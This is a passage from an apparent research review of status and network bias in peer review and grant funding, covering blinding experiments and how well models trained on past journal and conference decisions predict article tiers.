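Proposals with hidden names did worse in general, probably because they arrived during a rush, so the researchers compared the chairs' advantage with and without the name shown. It was 10 points with the name shown and 3.4 points with it hidden, so the name accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. The published version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters. The effect is surprisingly large, because anyone who opened the proposal could read all the names on its front page.

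The figure is less solid than it seems. An ordinary proposal had only a 5.5% chance of publication, so its chance could not fall by many percentage points when names were hidden. In proportional terms, hiding names hurt the chairs less, cutting their rate by three-quarters and the ordinary authors' rate by nine-tenths. This problem does not entirely account for the result. When Simcoe and Waguespack measured status by an author's past IETF publications and allowed for the date of submission, the general penalty for hidden names shrank, and the name still explained about two-thirds of the status advantage. When they included both measures of status, however, only past publications mattered, so readers may have been responding to a track record more than to rank. The estimate for chairs also rests on just 127 proposals with a chair's name hidden.

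Names mattered at least partly because they drew attention. When a chair's name was missing, engineers discussed the proposal on fewer mailing lists. Hiding the name made no difference for a further 1,326 proposals, most of which working groups had commissioned and which people were going to read anyway. Attention also brings comments and revisions, which can improve a proposal. An evaluator that reads only the final text of such proposals could judge them correctly and still favour authors whose names had brought them that help.

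Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether reviewers held chairs to a lower standard. If so, the chairs' published proposals should be worse on average and attract fewer citations. Later IETF documents cited them more than other proposals, patents cited them about equally, and the evidence from academic journals was unclear. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that engineers used names as a reasonable hint about quality, which would be statistical discrimination and still count as status bias.

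### Running history eight times

A journal's archive shows which papers succeeded, but not which would have succeeded if a few early decisions had gone differently. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts observed such alternative outcomes for pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people to a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors chose what to download without knowing what others had chosen, and the researchers used these downloads to measure each song's appeal. They randomly assigned the other visitors to one of eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, where visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

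Showing listeners the counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, since different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Appeal still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result.

The songs had no famous authors, and choosing a free download is very different from refereeing a paper. But the experiment does show that cumulative advantage can arise without differences in talent, which studies of real careers cannot fully establish. It also suggests that a model trained on thousands of songs would tend to average out each song's lucky start. A model would be more likely to learn from a researcher's lucky start, because it goes on the CV and accompanies every later submission.

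### Connected reviewers who know more

Personal and professional ties are harder to study than fame, because a reviewer who is close to an applicant usually also understands the applicant's work. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) separated the effects of closeness and understanding in almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

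The separation depends on how the chance of funding changes with quality. In this invented example, applications are either weak or strong:

| Chance of funding | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No connected reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Connected reviewer, favouritism only | 15% | 25% |
| Connected reviewer, better knowledge only | 5% | 25% |
| Connected reviewer, both | 10% | 30% |

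Favouritism raises the chances of all favoured applicants by the same amount. Better knowledge of applicants helps strong ones and hurts weak ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart. When both operate, the average chance rises and the gap between strong and weak applicants widens.

To apply this, Li needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications too. NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if they don't get the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers the applicants published too soon after the review for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

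Li counted a reviewer and an applicant as connected if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good applicants get cited more, so simply comparing connected and unconnected applicants would have been misleading. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar records but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

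Each additional permanent committee member connected to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. The correlation between quality and funding was also over 50% higher for connected applicants. Li estimated that if committees treated connected applicants as strangers, removing both the favouritism and the knowledge, the quality of funded research would fall by 2 to 3%. The later published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), is a little more cautious and finds that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

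This complicates any plan to clean a gatekeeping record before training on it. At NIH, deleting every decision in which a reviewer had a connection to the author would remove the decisions most affected by favouritism, but also those in which the committee was best at telling good work from bad. Keeping the decisions and subtracting the favouritism would be better, but Li needed a separate measure of quality to estimate the favouritism, and most gatekeeping records don't include one.

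The connections Li measures are also mainly intellectual. A reviewer who has cited an applicant may never have met them and may just like the topic. The favouritism would then partly be a preference for the field's own questions, which would remain after names were removed because the text still shows the topic. Close reviewers don't always favour work like their own, however. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own field. Perhaps when reviewers can't see names, their expertise mostly helps them find faults.

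Scott Carrell, David Figlio and Lester Lusher studied submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources* in *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (2022). Authors were more likely to avoid immediate rejection if they had attended the same doctoral programme as the handling editor or had once been the editor's colleague. Referees were also more likely to evaluate a paper positively if its author came from their own doctoral programme or was a former colleague. Editors don't assign papers at random, so the researchers used statistical controls to compare similar cases. These ties are closer than Li's to what people usually mean by connections, but it is harder to tell how much of the advantage is favouritism, because a referee may know from years of shared seminars that a former classmate checks the data carefully.

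Even if the connections at NIH improve decisions on balance, they may do other harm. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a field that looks like a club will put off minority students or students from rural institutions. People who never enter the field submit no applications, so this harm appears in neither the funder's records nor Li's estimate of funded quality.

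### Quality and noise in the same records

Gatekeeping records also contain information about quality, which gives people a reason to train AI evaluators on them and makes the influence of status and connections matter more. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Other journals later published most of the rejected ones. Among these, manuscripts that editors had rejected without review received fewer citations than those they had sent to referees, and manuscripts with lower referee scores received fewer than those with higher scores. The journals' own prestige can't easily explain this, since none of the rejected papers appeared in them. The gatekeepers did much worse with the most cited papers. The three journals had rejected the top 14 in the sample, 12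 of them without review.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha found a similar relationship among NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008, in a paper reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This held after they allowed for the investigator's publications, past grants and institution, so the panels knew something that the CV alone did not reveal. But the scores may be too coarse to separate the strongest applications. Lab Manager reports that Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found very little difference in later citations between the top-ranked projects and those at the 20th percentile, although review could separate the top 20% from the bottom half. A funder with money for only the top tenth therefore has to set its cutoff in the range where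 scores are least useful for predicting citations.

Conferences have measured noise directly by reviewing papers twice. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Two lotteries that each accepted 22.5% of papers, roughly the committees' rate, would have disagreed about 35%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%. In both years, rerunning the process would have replaced around half of the accepted papers. A rule that rejected every paper would have agreed with either committee about as often as the committees agreed with each other.

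These experiments estimate e in the formula score = Q + bS + e. They do not separate Q from bS, since two committees can agree on a paper because of its quality or a shared bias. NeurIPS hid authors' names from referees, which should have made b smaller, but referees may still have recognised famous groups by their topics.

### Quality that nobody measured

All the studies of status and connections must assume that the work or people they compare are equally good. Bol and colleagues relied on nearly equal panel scores, and Azoulay and colleagues on journals and past citations. Li's matching was so strict that most applications counted as having no citations. If gatekeepers noticed merit that these measures miss, and that merit rises with status, the estimates will overstate bias. But if readers prefer the same famous names as editors do, the papers that editors favoured will collect more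 citations, and the editors' bias will look like good judgment.

A work's apparent success can mislead even when prestige plays no part. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, point out that prestige so strongly affects whom real scientists choose to learn from that nobody can study the effect of success alone. They therefore simulated scientists who could see how well one another's theories fitted the available data but knew nothing of reputations. Communities that copied the most successful-looking theories discarded bad ones efficiently, but they explored fewer alternatives and overestimated how good their theories were. Louis and Dubova could measure this error only because they knew the truth about the world they had simulated. A journal with no status bias could still build up a record of overrated ideas, though a simulation can't show how often real journals do.

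The estimates also don't combine into a single figure for how much of a gatekeeping record is due to status. The Dutch result is a difference in later grants among people near a funding line, where luck matters most, and provides little evidence about applicants whom every panel would fund. The prize study measures citations, and the IETF study measures publication in a community that sees authors' names throughout. An experiment that randomly hides names from some reviewers can at least ensure that both groups judge the same work. Without such an experiment, a researcher who finds that a famous author's paper did better than a matched paper by an unknown one can't show that the two papers were equally good, no matter how many controls the study includes.

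## Randomised experiments with anonymous review

In single-blind review, referees know who wrote a paper, but the authors do not know who the referees are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Several journals, conferences and funders have chosen at random which referees see authors' names.

Famous authors' papers may be better on average, but if chance decides which referees see the names, the quality gap should be about the same in both conditions. Suppose famous authors' papers score 1.5 points above others when referees see the names and 1 point above when they don't. The extra half-point measures status bias, the b in score = Q + bS + e. The experiment needs papers by unknown authors too, because referees may be harsher on anonymous work whoever wrote it.

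These experiments tend to underestimate b because some referees work out who the author is. If a third of the referees in the anonymous condition recognise the author and react as they would to the name, the experiment will measure a true bias of 0.75 points as 0.5.

### Real papers at an economics journal

From 1987 to 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind refereeing. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that referees were more critical when they didn't know who the author was, and that the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed this way. Anonymity made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities or colleges. According to a summary in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), authors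 at mid-ranked universities, outside academia or abroad did better when referees could see their names.

Simple prestige bias would not produce this pattern. Referees may already have known the top departments' papers from seminars and drafts, in which case removing the names would have hidden little, but that would not explain why authors at low-ranked universities gained nothing from anonymity.

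Tomkins and colleagues convert Blank's results into odds multipliers. Odds are the chance of a favourable decision divided by the chance of an unfavourable one, so a multiplier of 2 turns a 20% chance into 33%. Showing names multiplied the odds for authors at top-50 universities by 1.02 relative to other authors, a negligible change, and the odds for women by 0.80. The effect on women would matter if the estimate were accurate, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

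The journal adopted double-blind review anyway. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes the journal's editor, Orley Ashenfelter, who believed the board voted for the change because anonymity affected which papers were accepted, even though the nature of any bias was unclear. The American Economic Association dropped the policy in 2011, partly because authors were posting drafts online.

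### One manuscript, several names

In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors' names and prestigious institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the same journals. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and the journals might have rejected many of them even then, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

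Kanu Okike and colleagues (2016) did include a comparison. They wrote a fake manuscript about training surgical teams to communicate better, and an orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers, of whom 119 completed a review. Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as authors, and others saw no names. The odds of a favourable recommendation were about 3.1 times higher with the names, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%. The effect was statistically significant, but 119 reviewers are too few to estimate its size very precisely. Because the manuscript was fake, nobody could have recognised it from an earlier draft. However, the experiment had no version by an unknown author, so it cannot separate a bonus for fame from a general penalty for anonymity like the one Blank found.

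Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 people to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of Smith's with 42 citations. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named neither and 28.5% when it named Inoua. (These are probably shares of the people who replied, since the 821 who agreed are only a quarter of those invited.) The name therefore affected who reviewed the paper as well as what they thought of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers randomly assigned the people who had accepted an invitation without a name to review a version of the paper that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

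The paper was reviewed by 534 people, in five groups that differed in the invitation and the version they received. Under Smith's name, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name was given and 65% under Inoua's name. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between each named version and the anonymous one has a margin of error of at most about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Anonymity alone can't explain the results, because more reviewers recommended rejection under Inoua's name than with no name.

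However, the experiment used only one manuscript, and anonymous reviewers were almost evenly split on it. An author's name probably matters most in such close cases. A laureate and a near-unknown are also extreme cases. The two names may also have suggested different ethnic backgrounds, so status may not explain the whole gap.

### Two committees for one conference

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested how authors' names affected reviews of its real submissions in 2017. Tomkins and colleagues randomly divided its reviewers into two committees of 121 people each. One committee saw the authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing software and the other did not. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each committee. They used the average verdict of the reviewers who saw no names as a measure of the paper's quality, then tested whether the other committee favoured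 some authors more than this measure predicted.

Seeing authors' names affected reviewers' judgments in the WSDM experiment. For a paper with a 20% chance of a positive review, the estimates imply that a famous author (one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 papers overall) raised the chance to 29%, an author from a top-50 university to 28%, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook to 34%. Average scores were about the same in the committee that saw names and the one that didn't, so the names seem to have shifted approval from some authors to others without increasing the total.

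The other results were not statistically significant. Papers with a female author had odds 0.78 times those of other papers. Shared nationality between paper and reviewer, a crude test of network bias, had an odds multiplier of 1.15. The margin of error includes an advantage as large as the one for famous authors, so this is weak evidence that network bias is absent.

### The dispute over the WSDM analysis

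*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) argues that the WSDM test can detect bias where none exists. Reviewers who didn't see names agreed only weakly with each other (correlation 0.38), so their average verdict is a rough guide to a paper's merit. If famous authors do write better papers, adjusting for that verdict removes only part of their real advantage, and the rest looks like bias. In the paper's simulations, reviewers had no bias and agreed with each other more than WSDM's did, yet a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could raise one at least half the time. Larger samples made the problem worse because they made the remaining advantage easier to detect.

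By a rough calculation, noise could account for the whole famous-author effect if famous authors' papers scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the rest with names hidden. For the company effect, the gap would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations. Gaps of that size are possible but large.

Stelmakh and colleagues also object that the model assumes a particular curve relating quality to approval and treats a reviewer's verdicts as independent, although a lenient reviewer is usually lenient with every paper. Bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review, creates another problem. Reviewers who saw authors' names bid for an average of 20 papers, compared with 25 for those who did not, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The software then used the bids to assign papers, so a famous author's paper could go to an admirer in the committee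 that saw names and to someone interested only in the topic in the other.

Tomkins and colleagues had already accepted the point about bidding in the journal version of their study, *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017). They reply that, over the whole process of bidding, assignment and scoring, reviewers who knew the names were still much more positive about famous authors and top institutions. This supports the result as a measure of the effect of single-blind review at a conference, but not as a measure of how a name affects one reviewer's judgment. The broader measure may be more relevant to training data, since a record contains the scores the whole process produced. The reply does not answer the objection about noise. They discuss the weak agreement between reviewers mainly as a reason to assign more reviewers to each paper.

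Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that WSDM's reviewers were unbiased. They recommend directly comparing reviews by people who saw the authors' names with reviews by people who didn't. If names have no effect, then when two such reviewers disagree about a paper, the one who saw the names should be the more favourable equally often for famous and unknown authors. Outsiders probably can't run this test on the WSDM reviews, because Tomkins and colleagues protected privacy by releasing only summary statistics. A future trial could also avoid the bidding problem by hiding names from everyone until the software has assigned the papers, then showing them to a random half of each paper's reviewers.

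### Grant applications with identities removed

Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were about half as likely as white scientists to win research funding from NIH. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the racial gap in review scores. The redaction also hid applicants' reputations and institutions.

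The experiment used 1,200 old applications: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched to them on earlier scores and other characteristics, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Three reviewers scored each application in its original form and three others scored a redacted version. On NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst.

| Applicants | Identity shown | Identity hidden |
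|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the gap, entirely because white applicants' scores got worse. In the matched comparison, the preregistered main test, the gap narrowed by 0.12 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.29), which is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that identity has no effect, because the study had just a 70% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations, about twice the change observed. The comparison with randomly chosen white applicants did show a significant effect.

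Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may have given well-known applicants credit for their reputations, or redaction may have removed necessary context, for example if a leading expert on a technique had relied on their name instead of fully describing the method. If the second explanation is right, the effect should fade once applicants learn to write for anonymous review.

Another NIH-funded experiment put invented names on applications, some typical of white Americans and some of Black Americans, and found "little to no race or gender bias" in initial reviews. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the researchers did not systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the experiment's purpose. Still, the two experiments are compatible, because invented names have no reputation attached. If reviewers respond to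 reputation more than to race, only removing real identities would change the scores.

### The ecology trial and its predecessors

From 2019 to 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned 3,739 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review and sent 1,432 of them to referees. Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, found that anonymous papers received lower ratings on average, as at the *American Economic Review*. Hiding names did not change the differences between men and women. First authors from richer countries, or from countries with higher English proficiency, did much better than others, but only when referees saw their names. This advantage may partly reflect the prestige of institutions in those countries, though country is only a loose proxy for prestige.

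Hilda Bastian is less convinced in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs). She could not find a protocol that set out the analyses in advance, and the trial ran for three years instead of the planned two. The main analysis also counts both invitations to revise and rejections that allow resubmission as successes, although the invitations nearly always lead to publication and the rejections do so less reliably. One of the results about country was statistically significant only when both were included. In the first two years, 53% of referees in the anonymous condition guessed whose work they were reading.

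The journal's editors knew who the authors were throughout. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalysed the data and found that, among papers with high ratings, editors were more likely to invite a revision if the first author was a man from a highly developed country. They suggest hiding authors' identities from editors too.

Bastian lists nine other randomised trials, mostly at medical journals, and most of them found no effect. In the *BMJ*'s trial of 467 manuscripts, 42% of referees correctly identified the authors. But many of these trials tested whether anonymity improves refereeing, not whether referees favour famous authors. One of them, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, found that reports were slightly better when names were hidden, scoring 3.5 compared with 3.1 on a five-point scale. If names help some authors and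 hurt others equally, as they may have done at WSDM, a trial that measures only the average effect will find none.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors and gave lower ratings to Asian first authors than to white ones. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but much of that disagreement was noise. Ratings from the two systems predicted eventual publication about equally well, which counts against the argument that names give reviewers useful information about quality.

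### ICLR's change of policy

ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compares 5,027 submissions from before and after the switch. The most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly, though by less than supporters of anonymity might have hoped. Papers rejected before the switch were cited more than those rejected afterwards, which may mean that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers when they couldn't see the authors' names. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) adds that reviewers disagreed with one another more after the switch. They may have agreed more before it partly because they shared a preference for famous laboratories.

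This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at ICLR could have contributed. An earlier comparison of this kind misled people after the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001. The journal then published more papers with female first authors, but critics found a similar rise at comparable journals that had not changed their rules.

### How large are the effects?

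The table gives odds multipliers for showing a name instead of hiding it. The NIH figures are approximate conversions from review scores, and the intervals for the laureate experiment assume equal groups.

| Experiment | Name or affiliation shown | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | Top-50 university | 1.02 | Not significant |
| *American Economic Review* | Woman | 0.80 | Not significant |
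| Orthopaedics journal | Two past presidents | 3.1 | Significant |
| WSDM | Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| WSDM | Top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| WSDM | Top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| WSDM | At least one woman | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |
| Laureate experiment | Nobel laureate | 3.1 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| Laureate experiment | Little-known author | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| NIH | White applicant, compared with matched Black applicant | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
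| NIH | White applicant chosen at random, compared with Black applicant | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

The result at *Functional Ecology* would be an advantage for authors from richer countries, which Fox and colleagues describe as large. The result at ICLR would be a modest advantage for the most prestigious authors.

The largest effects come from experiments that put very famous names on a single manuscript. The WSDM effects are smaller, perhaps because its famous authors were less famous, or because the manuscripts carried no names and reviewers saw the names only in the software. The evidence is stronger for status bias than for prestige bias, for which the two randomised estimates differ (1.02 at the economics journal and 1.58 at WSDM).

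### What a blinded record still contains

An evaluator trained on double-blind decisions learns from the judgments of referees who mostly did not see authors' names. The ICLR records that Yu and colleagues used were double-blind except for those from 2017, and Weng and colleagues used only ICLR records from 2024, which were also double-blind. These records are probably less influenced by authors' identities than the journal tiers that Gong and colleagues used, since journal editors often see names.

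Double-blind referees still recognise some authors. NIH's reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of redacted reviews, even though staff had spent hours removing clues from each application. Models can sometimes identify authors from anonymised text too. Where editors see names, as at *Functional Ecology*, the final decision can reintroduce bias absent from the referees' scores, so a developer who has both scores and decisions should probably train on the scores.

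Anonymity also doesn't remove the effect of unequal resources. A rich laboratory can run a larger experiment, which will impress a referee who doesn't know who ran it. The evaluator should learn to reward the larger experiment if target quality means the strength of the finished work, but if it means the promise of the idea, the referee's scores favour well-funded researchers.

Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous. Fox and colleagues expect authors from richer, English-speaking countries to choose anonymity least often, because they benefit most from showing their names. In such a journal's records, a missing name could itself be a cue to the author's status.

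### Two evaluators from one trial

A randomised trial could also measure how much status bias an evaluator learns from referees' decisions. Researchers would train one model on the decisions of referees who saw authors' names and an otherwise identical model on the decisions of referees who did not. Both models would receive only the text of each paper. They would then score the same new papers, and the researchers would check whether the gap between high-status authors' scores and other authors' scores is larger in the first model. Comparing these gaps, instead of the models' average scores, cancels out any tendency of anonymous review to lower all scores equally.

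In the earlier four-group example, showing names gave high-status authors a 20-point advantage, and a stylistic marker revealed status well enough for a text-only model to learn 16 of those points. A model trained on fully anonymous decisions would learn none, so the two models would differ by 16 points. If a quarter of the anonymous referees recognised authors and reacted to them, this model would learn 4 points and the difference would be 12. The test would then underestimate the status bias the first model learned. It would also miss any bias that both sets of decisions share, such as a taste for fashionable topics. Researchers would also need to train two models on random halves of the same set of decisions to see how much models differ by chance.

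None of the trials described here included this step. Islev and colleagues' admissions experiment came close, but they had planted the bias themselves.

Existing trials are not well suited to it. *Functional Ecology* sent about 700 papers to referees in each condition, far fewer than the thousands of pitches that Gong and colleagues used for a single field. At that size, even a direct estimate of bias in the referees' decisions would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, before adding any error from the models. The trial's open data is a single 182-kilobyte table, too small to include the papers. NIH's design is better because each application has scores from both kinds of reviewer, so the two models could train on identical texts. However, there are only 1,200 applications, and they are confidential.

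A conference as large as AAAI could collect enough reviews in one year. Tomkins and colleagues decided against assigning each paper to a single condition, because authors could reasonably complain that their assignment had hurt their chances. Giving every paper some reviewers from each condition, as WSDM did, avoids that complaint and provides two labels for the same text.

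## Accuracy tests of models trained on past decisions

Developers usually test a trained evaluator on past decisions kept out of its training. The share it predicts correctly, called held-out accuracy, measures how often it agrees with the gatekeepers. The meaning of that agreement depends on how the gatekeepers decided.

Take the invented pool from the theory section, where the panel gave more weight to quality in one version and to status in the other. Two very simple evaluators would match the panel's decisions at these rates:

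| Evaluator | Panel that favours quality | Panel that favours status |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all good papers, ignores status | 70% | 60% |
| Accepts all high-status papers, ignores quality | 60% | 70% |

A developer who measures 70% accuracy can't tell from that number which evaluator they have. With the second panel, a perfect judge of quality gets the lower score.

### Eight fields and four tiers

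Gong and colleagues tested their models on 120 pitches in management and 200 in each of seven other social sciences, all from articles that appeared after June 30, 2025. The pitches were split evenly among four tiers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In each field, they trained three inexpensive models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches.

| Field | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
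|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, or 9 in management, and choosing the best of several models on the same test slightly inflates the results. The effect is still clear, because training raised accuracy for all 24 combinations of model and field, by 35 points on average. A short description without names evidently contains a lot of information about where an article appeared.

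### The comparison with editors

In management, 48 editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Individually, they matched the journal's tier 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote matched it for 41.6% of the 89 pitches on which they didn't tie. The best model matched it for 59.2% of all 120 pitches. Two trained models averaged together scored 62.9% on the 89 pitches, so leaving out the ties doesn't explain the gap.

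The editors and the models had different tasks, however. The survey asked editors how good the research idea was, on a scale of Top, Top−, Good and Fair. Gong and colleagues converted the answers into tiers and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the journal's tier. An editor who correctly saw that a modest idea had reached a top journal because of its data would have been marked wrong. The models had also learned where the lines between tiers fall from labelled examples, while the editors had only written criteria to go by. The editors' votes clustered in the middle tiers, which lowers accuracy on a test with tiers of equal size, even for someone who ranks the ideas well.

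Each pitch had ratings from only about three editors, but a bigger panel might not have helped much. A second panel of 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote reached 40.8% accuracy. A fairer test would rank the pitches by average rating, divide the list into four equal parts and score the result. The ratings are public, so anyone could try this.

The editors' and the models' correct answers overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Of the 89 pitches, both judged 24 correctly, only the models 32, only the editors 13, and neither 20. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 23 pitches. Gong and colleagues see an opportunity here, because a system that could always tell which was right when the two disagreed would score 77.5%. But if editors and models were detecting the same quality in an idea, they should have succeeded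 on the same pitches more often than chance. With 89 pitches, a strong association would probably have shown up, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some of the editors' errors may be differences in taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research proposals in pairs, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Models trained on citations or publication decisions learn an aggregate preference, which an individual editor may not share.

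### Why untrained models do badly

Gong and colleagues take the untrained models' low scores as evidence that surface cues can't explain their results, but training may be what links those cues to the labels. Suppose that most research on religious belief appears in journals of the lowest tier. An untrained model can easily identify a pitch's topic, but nothing in the prompt links that topic to the lowest label, "limited", because the prompt is about scholarly contribution and doesn't mention journals. After a few hundred labelled examples, the model can learn that pitches on this topic usually have that label. Its accuracy then rises well above chance, although it has become no better at judging ideas. Untrained models would therefore score near chance whether training teaches judgment or only the link between a cue and a tier.

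In a side experiment, the researchers defined the tiers in the prompt by well-known lists of management journals. General-purpose models then often went through the lists in their reasoning and matched the pitch to a family of journals by its style and topic. The researchers regarded this as leakage and excluded this version from their main comparison. The changed prompt didn't bring the general models close to the trained ones, which is some evidence for the researchers' view. Still, a rough idea of what appears on a list is much less useful than thousands of labelled pitches from the 19 journals in question.

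The untrained models were also better at judging pitches than their scores on the four-tier test indicate. In a separate test, a model saw two management pitches side by side and chose the better one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chose the pitch from the higher-tier journal in 76.0% of 300 pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. Half of the pairs came from neighbouring tiers, and the trained model was right about 78.7% of those and 90% of the rest. Gong and colleagues present this as evidence that training produces a general sense of order, since the model had not been trained on pairs. But the model had most of this ability before training, which added about 8 points to its accuracy on pairs while raising its accuracy at naming the exact tier from roughly chance to 55.0%. Much of the improvement on the four-tier test may therefore come from learning where the boundaries between tiers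 lie. Consistent with this, six of the 11 general-purpose models in the management test never rated any pitch "limited".

Huang and Zhou (2026) found the same problem with conference papers in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score abstracts submitted to ICLR from 1 to 10. On a sample of 232 papers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the reviewers' scores, but it gave failing scores to only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below the acceptance line. On all 11,513 submissions, its decisions at first agreed with the reviewers' no better than chance. Huang and Zhou then moved the cutoff, without training the model, so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Agreement rose but was still poor, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

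In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

### Journals the models had already seen

A stricter test would leave whole journals out of the training data. A model that has learned what makes an idea strong should do well on pitches from a strong journal that was left out, while one that has learned what particular journals publish should do badly. Gong and colleagues report no such test within any field. Their test pitches are new, but they come from the same lists of journals as the training pitches.

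This gap is serious because many of the journals cover a single subject. In psychology, the lowest tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*, *Ecopsychology* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. The next tier up has journals about ageing, happiness and community psychology. The second-highest tier has four journals, including one on research methods and one on environmental psychology. Two of the four journals in the top tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research, and a pitch could easily reveal that a paper is a review. The models reached 85.5% in psychology, but a model could place many of the psychology pitches correctly by recognising their subject. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the result to psychology's standardised conventions for writing papers.

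Economics shows a similar pattern. The best model recognised 74% of the pitches from the third tier and 80% of those from the lowest. These two tiers include journals of economic history, health economics, agricultural economics and insurance mathematics. The model recognised only 46% of the pitches from the top tier, whose five journals publish on every subject. But subject can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest tier in political science includes journals about Scandinavia, Switzerland and post-communist countries, and the best model recognised only 46% of its pitches.

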